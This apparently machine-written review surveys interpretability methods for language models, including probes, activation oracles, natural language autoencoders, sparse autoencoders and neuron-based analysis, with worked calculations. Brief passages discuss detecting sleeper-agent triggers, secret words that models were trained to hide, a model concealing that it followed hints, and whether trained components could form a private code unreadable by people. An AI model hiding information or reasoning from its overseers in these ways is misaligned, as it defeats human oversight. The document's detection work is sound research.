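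Another objection is that the results are correct but unsurprising. A model that answers two-step questions in one pass has to store the result of the first step somewhere, and the residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next. If many circuits produce and use the concept "basketball", it is efficient for them to share one direction for it. Nanda makes this argument and had expected something like a working memory before reading the paper. Pre-caching, or storing information for later tokens, is another reason to expect one.

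This is a good reason not to treat the J-space as a sign of something humanlike. The findings are still informative, because the general argument predicts only that shared directions exist. It doesn't predict that they would line up with single words closely enough for an averaged matrix to find them, which Nanda did find surprising. It also doesn't predict that less than a sixth of a concept's variance would account for most of its effect on silent reasoning.

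For practical work, Nanda recommends the J-lens for suggesting hypotheses about what a model is doing but is more doubtful about using it to confirm them. A reader who commented on the review tested this on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting that behaviour on new data, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for calling the lens better.

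## Reading middle layers with trained classifiers and language models

A lens shows only words, but a model may also encode things that no single word expresses, such as whether a statement is true or a blogger's age. Researchers look for these by training a second system to read the activations. A probe is a classifier for one property, which the researcher chooses in advance. An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes an activation in sentences or answers questions about it. A verbalizer can express much more than a probe, but it can also be wrong in more ways, because a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything.

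### Training and testing a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a middle layer encodes the sentiment of film reviews. They run the model on 1,000 labelled reviews and save the activation h at the last token of each. A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b,

where w is a direction and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until positive reviews tend to score above zero and negative ones below. With w = (1, −2), b = 1 and h = (3, 1), the score is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so the probe predicts a positive review.

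If the activation has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers and only 1,000 reviews to fit. It could probably match every review's label even if the labels were random. Researchers therefore keep some reviews out of training and report accuracy only on those.

Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, and Barez and colleagues advise looking at the whole curve as well as its peak. Low accuracy at a layer doesn't show that the information is absent, since the layer may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

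Accuracy on held-out data can still overstate how good a probe is. A probe for parts of speech could learn to recognise which word an activation came from and memorise that "dog" is a noun. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task in 2019, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

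If a probe scores 92% on real labels and 80% on random labels, its selectivity is 12 points. Such a probe is good enough at memorising that the 92% says little about how the model encodes grammar. A simpler probe with scores of 89% and 55% would have a selectivity of 34 points, which is better evidence despite the lower accuracy. (All four scores are invented.)

A more powerful probe can also work out a property that the model never computed. If an activation encodes two digits separately, a large enough probe could learn to multiply them, and its success would not mean that the model had computed the product. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with probes trained on random representations.

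### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a simple, selective probe can't show that the model uses the information; that requires an intervention. The probe may have found something that only correlates with the property. For example, word frequency varies by part of speech, so a direction for frequency would partly predict part of speech. The information may also be left over from earlier layers.

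For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and others of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers averaged the model's activations for exchanges in which it answered "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for "no". The resulting direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, although the researchers used no examples of the trigger to find it. MacDiarmid and others thought this worked because the two kinds of activation were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The probe is therefore useful for detecting triggered prompts, but it reveals little about what the model represents.

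### Early and late probes for jealousy

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, compared probes across all the layers of eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They looked for jealousy and two of its causes: someone else doing better, and the activity mattering to one's self-image. For each, they used 200 pairs of very short stories. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words too.

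The probe's direction was the average difference in activation between the two stories in a pair. Shou and Guan checked on held-out pairs whether the story with more of the property scored higher, where chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers, rose in the middle, and settled near 100% in the middle-to-late layers.

Some probes were also very accurate in the first few layers but did poorly when applied to later ones. Shou and Guan suggest that these early probes had picked up something superficial, such as sentence length. That is plausible, but the probes could also transfer poorly because later layers encode the same information along a different direction. Testing the early probes in their own layers, on new stories matched for length and wording, would help distinguish the two explanations.

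The near-perfect accuracy in later layers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each prompt asked the model to rate the property as "High" or "Low", and the probe read the last token before the answer. The researchers had dropped the pairs that the model rated wrongly, so a late-layer probe could succeed just by detecting whether the model was about to write "High" or "Low".

The study's placebo test is more reassuring, because it shows that the method doesn't link jealousy to just any property of a story. Shou and Guan built the same kind of probe for whether a story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. On a separate set of stories, the readings for the two causes strongly predicted the reading for jealousy, while the weekday reading contributed almost nothing.

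### Language models as readers

A probe needs labelled examples for each property, so it can't find a property that nobody thought to label. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) requires no labels or training because it uses the model to interpret its own activations. The method copies an activation from one prompt into a second prompt designed to make the model express it in words. One such prompt is a list of repetitions, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where the copied activation replaces the one at the question mark. The output is the text the model generates next.

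Without any training data, Patchscopes clearly beat probes on six of twelve factual and commonsense tasks and did about as well on five of the others. It can also show a meaning forming over several layers. Given activations from successive layers at the last word of "Alexander the Great", the model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. But models aren't trained to receive middle-layer activations inserted into unrelated prompts, and Barez and colleagues warn that this mismatch can distort or lose information.

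Training removes some of that mismatch. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) put an instruction before a piece of text, such as a request to reply with "triumphant hubris", and had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. They then trained a copy of the target model, called the decoder, to take activations from the text along with a question and give GPT's answer in ordinary language.

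In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this to about a million varied examples. Besides questions about instructions, their oracles learned to answer yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and to predict up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the activations. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

A prompt to the oracle gives the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at its placeholder, having first rescaled v to the length of h:

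h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|.

With h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The rescaling lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from these models. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The best oracles matched or beat the best competing method on three of four such tasks.

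### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle to answer questions about an activation only when they know the answers. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that doesn't need known answers, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

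The verbalizer is a copy of the target model that writes a description of the activation. Its prompt is an instruction to write four or five short passages about a vector, with the activation replacing one token's embedding. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

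Neither part works well at first, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as if it were a word. The team therefore began with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. In early experiments without this step, the descriptions in some runs became garbled even as reconstruction improved. But with this step, every description starts out in the style of another model's guesses about what a language model represents.

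Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. For the open models, the program samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares their reconstruction errors. If three descriptions give squared errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.4, so training makes the second description more likely and the first less likely. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its starting point. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error.

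The team reports reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

Suppose two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from the mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructions are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each has a squared error of 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. The FVE would be 0 if every reconstruction were the mean and 1 if every reconstruction were perfect.

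After the supervised step, FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of reinforcement learning it was 0.6 to 0.8.

### What the evaluations found

The team trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used five tests with known answers, in which a grader had to answer from the description alone. One test covered properties of the text. In another, a symbol marked one option in each of a series of multiple-choice questions, and the grader had to decide whether the symbol marked the right answers.

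Scores on all five tests rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. Opus 4.6's classification accuracy, for example, went from 83% to 86%. Opus had the lowest reconstruction score (FVE) of the three throughout training, yet its descriptions did best on four of the five tests, so reconstruction scores are a poor way to compare autoencoders for different models. The team also notes that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests don't show that an autoencoder is needed to get these answers.

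More training doesn't always improve the descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tracked a wider set of tests. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written, although reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that this information may not help much with reconstruction, so details that help more replace it.

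The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in transcripts much longer than that.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the work by averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging over 16 positions reduces something present at only one of them to a sixteenth of its strength, while something present at all 16 keeps its full strength. The results fit this. Secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of a reply, became harder to recover as the stretch grew. Signs that the model had made up a result were easier to find in longer stretches, until the stretch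 ran past the made-up part. Averaging could therefore suit representations that last over many tokens, provided the stretch is about the right length.

### Guessing from the text

A verbalizer can give a correct answer without reading it from the activation. Activations usually encode much of the preceding text, so the verbalizer may reconstruct that text and infer the answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and points out that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. If a user writes about homework and a school bus, an oracle might say that the model represents the user as a child, even if the model never inferred this.

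One check is to give the text to an ordinary language model and ask it the same question. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the age of bloggers, the period of book passages and the native language of essay writers. Under almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the autoencoder's descriptions of a few activations than with the text. This suggests that the descriptions contained something Qwen couldn't readily report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the autoencoder would add little here for someone with access to a stronger model.

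A description may also get only the general topic right. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by swapping the descriptions of two similar texts. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words but differ in who lent the book. If a judge asked who lent it gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 with the right description and 0.2 with the swapped one, the score is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4. A description that mentions only that a book was lent scores 0. Early in reinforcement learning, the average scores for three open models rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, so the descriptions became more specific to their activations.

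Questions add another source of guesswork, because they hint at what the answer might be. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question could shift scores by 10%. When asked why a model had replied as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Asking the same question in several ways, including ways that suggest the opposite answer, would expose some of this guesswork. A description that mentions a property unprompted is better evidence than an answer to a question about it.

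### Invented detail

Autoencoder descriptions often contain false statements about the text, which researchers call confabulations. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), includes a description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain it. In the team's analysis, false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the description for a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention.

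Lek and colleagues split descriptions into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the source text. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were contradicted or unsupported. An unsupported claim could still be true of the activation, for example if it describes what the model expects to come next, so these percentages aren't exact error rates. But they are too high for anyone to rely on a single specific claim.

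Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims on the Claude models stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased in all three open models they trained. Both findings may be right, since the two teams used different models and definitions. Neither supports the hope that better reconstruction would make descriptions more truthful.

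Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that there was little reason to expect it would, because a sentence can identify an activation without describing it correctly. If a text is about an unnamed Korean king, a description that names the wrong king could still help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise argues that faithfulness should be judged one claim at a time, since a description that mixes true and false claims can still produce a good reconstruction.

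A true description can also earn no reward, as Lek and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and that the description, "horizontal", is correct. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess would have an average error of (0 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4, which is also 2. The description earns no reward even though it rules out half the possibilities. In Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor cleans up a noisy copy of the activation, and ruling out directions helps with that task. Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported claims.

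The simplest check for invented detail is to read the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about the theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

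Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims about the text. Descriptions became considerably more accurate when they used the reward only for the last 50 training steps, but became vague when they used it for longer. None of these checks applies directly to claims about the model's reasoning, because the source text can't confirm those claims. A verbalizer that makes mistakes about the text may well make mistakes about the reasoning too.

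### A private code

The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a code that people can't read. For instance, the number of commas could give the reconstructor information about the activation even if the sentences meant nothing.

To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the wording of descriptions but kept their meaning, by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training, so the wording probably doesn't carry much hidden information. FVE fell much more when they removed contradictory claims or condensed a description to two or three sentences, but those changes also take out information.

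Paraphrasing a description would not reveal information encoded in the choice of claims, because a paraphrase keeps the claims. Lek and colleagues show a description of a text about a singer's stage name and real name, in which the verbalizer gives several incompatible real names, all of them wrong. The description is nonsense if taken literally, but it does convey that the text is about somebody's real name. A translator would keep all the false names, and the reconstructor could still use them. The drop in FVE after removing contradictions may be partly due to the reconstructor using false claims in this way, which would be a milder version of the problem that Šekrst and Geld describe.

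### The reader's own knowledge

A verbalizer is a full language model, so it can answer using facts stored in its own weights. If an activation encodes only "France" and someone asks for the capital, the verbalizer can still answer "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes has this limit, because the layers that run after the activation is copied can add information it didn't contain.

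Researchers can detect this by testing the verbalizer on information that the target model has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. The secret-word experiment with the oracles met this condition, since only the target had learned the word. An autoencoder in one of Anthropic's audits didn't meet it, because the team started it from a copy of the model they were investigating. Its weights therefore already held some of the knowledge it was supposed to find in the activations.

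In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version trained to keep a word secret, then had the autoencoder describe the difference. The subtraction removes most of what the two models have in common. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models tested.

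Swapping activations is a test that takes less work. The researcher replaces the activation and keeps the question and the possible answers the same. If replacing the activation for "France" with the one for "Japan" doesn't change the answer, the answer came from the question or from the reader model's memory. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses swaps like this to check that its rankings of concepts respond to the source.

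### Choosing between a lens, a probe and a verbalizer

| | Lens | Probe | Verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Nothing about the topic | A property and labelled examples | Nothing, or a question |
| Output | A ranked list of words | One score | Sentences |
| Cost per activation | Low | Very low | Up to hundreds of tokens of text |
| Typical error | Misses what no single word expresses | Finds a correlated property | Gives a plausible but false account |

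A lens is useful for finding an intermediate result that is probably one word, such as "spider" in the question about legs. It takes little enough compute to run at every layer and position, which helps show where the word first appears.

A probe is better than a verbalizer when researchers know which property they want to detect and need an error rate, for example when monitoring thousands of conversations for signs of deception. A probe's mistakes are easier to measure because each reading is a number that researchers can compare with a label.

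Verbalizers are most useful when nobody knows what to look for, or when the answer depends on how several concepts fit together. They may also pick up information that a linear probe would miss. Most of their errors are tolerable if the researcher treats each description as a hypothesis to test. For example, a description of a few activations might suggest that a model represents a user as a beginner, and a probe could then look for that representation across many conversations. The probe's training labels should come from a different source, or the probe will learn to repeat the verbalizer's mistakes.

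## Choosing the parts into which an activation is divided

To explain how a model gets from one layer to the next, researchers have to divide its activations into parts. For example, "a blue square" may describe an activation well even though later layers use the colour and the shape separately. The kind of part researchers choose, called the unit of analysis, limits what they can find. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, and that it represents cats along the direction (1, 1) and taxes along (1, −1). Someone who studies one neuron at a time will see the first neuron fire for both topics and conclude that the layer mixes them up, whereas someone who studies the two directions will find that the layer represents them separately.

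Researchers currently use at least six units:

| Unit | What it is | How researchers find it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One entry in the longer list inside an MLP | The network already has them | The model's own coordinates are meaningful |
| Direction | One line through activation space | Train a probe, or subtract one average activation from another | One number captures the concept |
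| Subspace | Several directions taken together | Look for directions that vary together, or search by intervention | The directions belong together |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | One direction from a large learned dictionary | Train a second network to rebuild activations | Each activation is a sum of a few parts |
| Role and filler | An item combined with its position, such as "cats" as subject | Fit vectors for a list of items and positions | The model combines the two in the same way every time |
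| Weight component | A simple piece of a weight matrix | Split the weights so that few pieces matter on any one input | The model needs few mechanisms at a time |

The MLP multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. If the output vector is (0.5, −1), an activation of 4 adds (2, −4). In most recent models, activations can also be negative. An activation of −4 would add (−2, 4), so researchers often count the two signs as separate units. Neurons don't account for what attention heads add to the residual stream.

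A single direction can be too small a unit, because some dimensions make sense only as a pair. If the months lie around a circle, as in the earlier example, with January at (1, 0), then April is at (0, 1) and October is at (0, −1). April and October both have a projection of 0 on the January direction, so measuring only that direction wouldn't tell them apart.

### Superposition

Most researchers who stopped using neurons as the parts did so because of superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that aren't quite perpendicular. Two dimensions allow only two perpendicular directions, but they can hold three concepts 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activation's projection is 1 onto that concept's direction and −0.5 onto each of the other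 two. A later layer that sets negative values to zero will then recover the correct strengths. But if the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its projection onto each of their directions is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

Concepts interfere with each other less in spaces with more dimensions. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in magnitude. If 20 other concepts are each present at strength 1, they typically change the reading of a given concept by about 0.036 × √20 ≈ 0.16.

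A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Superposition is only one possible explanation, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. The layer that represents cats and taxes has a polysemantic neuron without superposition, because its two concepts fit exactly into two dimensions.

Storing many concepts is also different from computing with them. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained model with no spare capacity to use superposition in the residual stream, where it has more need to compress information, but not in the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A toy model that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons had seemed to be a counterexample. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*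 traced the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task, and found that the advantage disappeared without it.

### The sparse-autoencoder objective

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover concepts from superposition. It has many more features than the activation has dimensions. From an activation h, it first computes a strength for each feature,

f = ReLU(E h + c),

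where E and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. It then rebuilds the activation from learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length 1:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

If h = (3, 1), b = 0 and the two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), then strengths of 3 and 1 rebuild the activation exactly and add up to 4. Using only the first feature, at strength 3, leaves a squared error of 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 2 for both features and 2.5 for the first alone, so using both is better. With λ = 2, the losses are 8 and 7, so dropping the weaker feature is better. The researcher chooses λ, and nothing about the model determines the right value.

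This penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mentions two alternatives, TopK and JumpReLU. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths, and JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. A transcoder is a similar dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can use it as a more readable substitute for the MLP.

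### Problems with learned dictionaries

Reconstruction is never perfect, and small errors can matter a lot. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. That estimate is now old. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* avoids the problem by adding the missing part of each activation back as a fixed term, which leaves the model's output unchanged but doesn't explain the missing part.

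Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have a feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. All of these features can be accurate, so there is no single correct number of features.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for the word "short" is (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the word itself. Two features rebuild it with a total strength of 2. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty on total strength pushes training towards the single feature. The "starts with S" feature then fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", and the exception isn't visible from the words on which it does fire.

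*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found neither problem by default in its transcoders, but did find that many features changed between training runs. The paper compared pairs of transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values. It counted a feature as stable if the other run had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both the direction it reads and the direction it writes. About 9,800 features were stable in a transcoder with 32,000, but only 22,000, or about 2%, were stable in one with a million. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each sign counts separately, and between 48% and 78% of the stable features, depending on the transcoder's size, closely matched one of these neurons.

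Some of this instability may come from the training method. In one of the TopK transcoders, many features that didn't match a neuron had stayed fairly close to their random starting values. In a JumpReLU version, most active features had moved much further. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that a substantial number of JumpReLU features recur across seeds without matching a neuron, but they haven't explained these features.

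Sparse autoencoders have also done badly on practical tasks. Kantamneni and others tested them on 113 classification tasks in 2025 and found that they did no better than logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts. In many settings, sparse autoencoders score about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability when the language model has random weights as when it has been trained. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore have little to do with anything the model learned.

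Dictionary features still detect some things that single neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The selected transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the selected neuron almost never did. Yet the neurons averaged 0.988 out of 1 on an ordinary probing test, so a good probing score doesn't show that a unit represents the concept. Gemma also translated the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that responded to other things too, while the transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure how far the model itself represents such features.

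Laboratories still work with these tools. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model internals, features Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, a suite of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3.

### The case for returning to neurons

Cammarata argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, Cammarata and Olah found in 2019 that a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

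Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the architecture, and 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

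Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect further, related things during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected unrelated things. The account is plausible, but a patient reader can find some link between almost any two topics, so the best evidence for it is the order in which the associations appear during training, rather than how sensible they look afterwards.

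Goodfire's companion study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), was more systematic. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9%.

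They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct jobs. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, which the team tested. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and then put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone in the test.

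The 95% is limited evidence because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from most other passages, but this would not show whether the neuron also fires for Utah. The simulation result is better evidence because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each token.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons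 generally represented concepts related to the fact.

One example shows why a neuron's output matters. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, but an automated description of what makes it fire doesn't mention the name.

Shabalin and Piotrowski support this with different evidence. In the late layers of 13 open transcoders, features that match a single neuron typically account for around half of all feature activations. They also kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B and applied a learned linear correction to the result. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

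### What critics can still dispute

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

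The post also notes that the Goodfire team left one expert untouched because it runs on every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. If all the neurons compete in one ranking, 12% is enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire used.

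A full account of one prediction would be extremely long if it had to cover 286,000 neurons, even if each neuron were easy to understand. Narrow tasks need far fewer neurons. About 100 are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes neuron circuits for this task as about as sparse and faithful as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features.

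Bushnaq's argument about sparse autoencoders also applies to the 2.9%. Even a small rise in loss, such as from 2.00 to 2.06 (invented figures), could correspond to a large reduction in training compute. Estimating that reduction would make the result easier to judge.

The two sides also use different tests of whether a neuron has one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, whether it has a short description and whether it plays a single causal role. A unit can pass one test and fail another, as the John neuron does by playing a single role, at least in the two cases shown, without firing on a coherent set of inputs. Shone and Dunlap's 1% concerns what a neuron adds in a given case, so it doesn't conflict with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Their reading also depends on the Jacobian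 lens, which can miss a second contribution that no single word expresses.

Researchers also disagree about weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but that the neuron became noticeably harder to interpret when they sampled from its full range. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses AI agents to sort a neuron's activations into groups by meaning, also reports polysemanticity that simpler methods had missed. The Goodfire team answers that strong activations, mainly those in the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, have most of the influence. That is reasonable for average performance, but a rare behaviour could still depend on weak activations. testingthewaters makes a related point about data, noting that one original aim of this research was to anticipate problems in situations that nobody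 had tested.

Older models offer some evidence against Cammarata's view. *Signal in the Noise* found pairs of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small that interfered with each other despite having unrelated meanings. But both models are tiny, and some of the unrelated pairs could be artifacts of the dictionaries. The two models also shared some of the interference patterns, so the interference can't be completely arbitrary.

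For studies of the middle, the depth at which neurons become useful matters as much as whether they are useful overall. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of transcoder activations that match single neurons rises from near zero in the early layers to over 50% through the middle of the model. Neurons may therefore be a poor unit at the start of the middle but become much better by its end.

### Patterns that belong to the data

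Any method that looks for patterns in activations without checking how later layers use them may find patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. Suppose a small model takes two numbers, x and y, and returns x + y, and y equals x² in all the data. The activations then lie on a curve, and a large dictionary will learn features for different stretches of it. But the model treats x and y as independent and doesn't use the curve, so it would still return 9 for (2, 7), which isn't on the curve.

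A dictionary can also miss the parts that the model does use. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder can describe each object with two active features, one for colour and one for shape, or with a single active feature for the whole object. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, so the autoencoder learns one feature for each of the four objects and none for colour or shape. Adjusting λ is unlikely to help, because one active feature is sparser than two at any value of λ.

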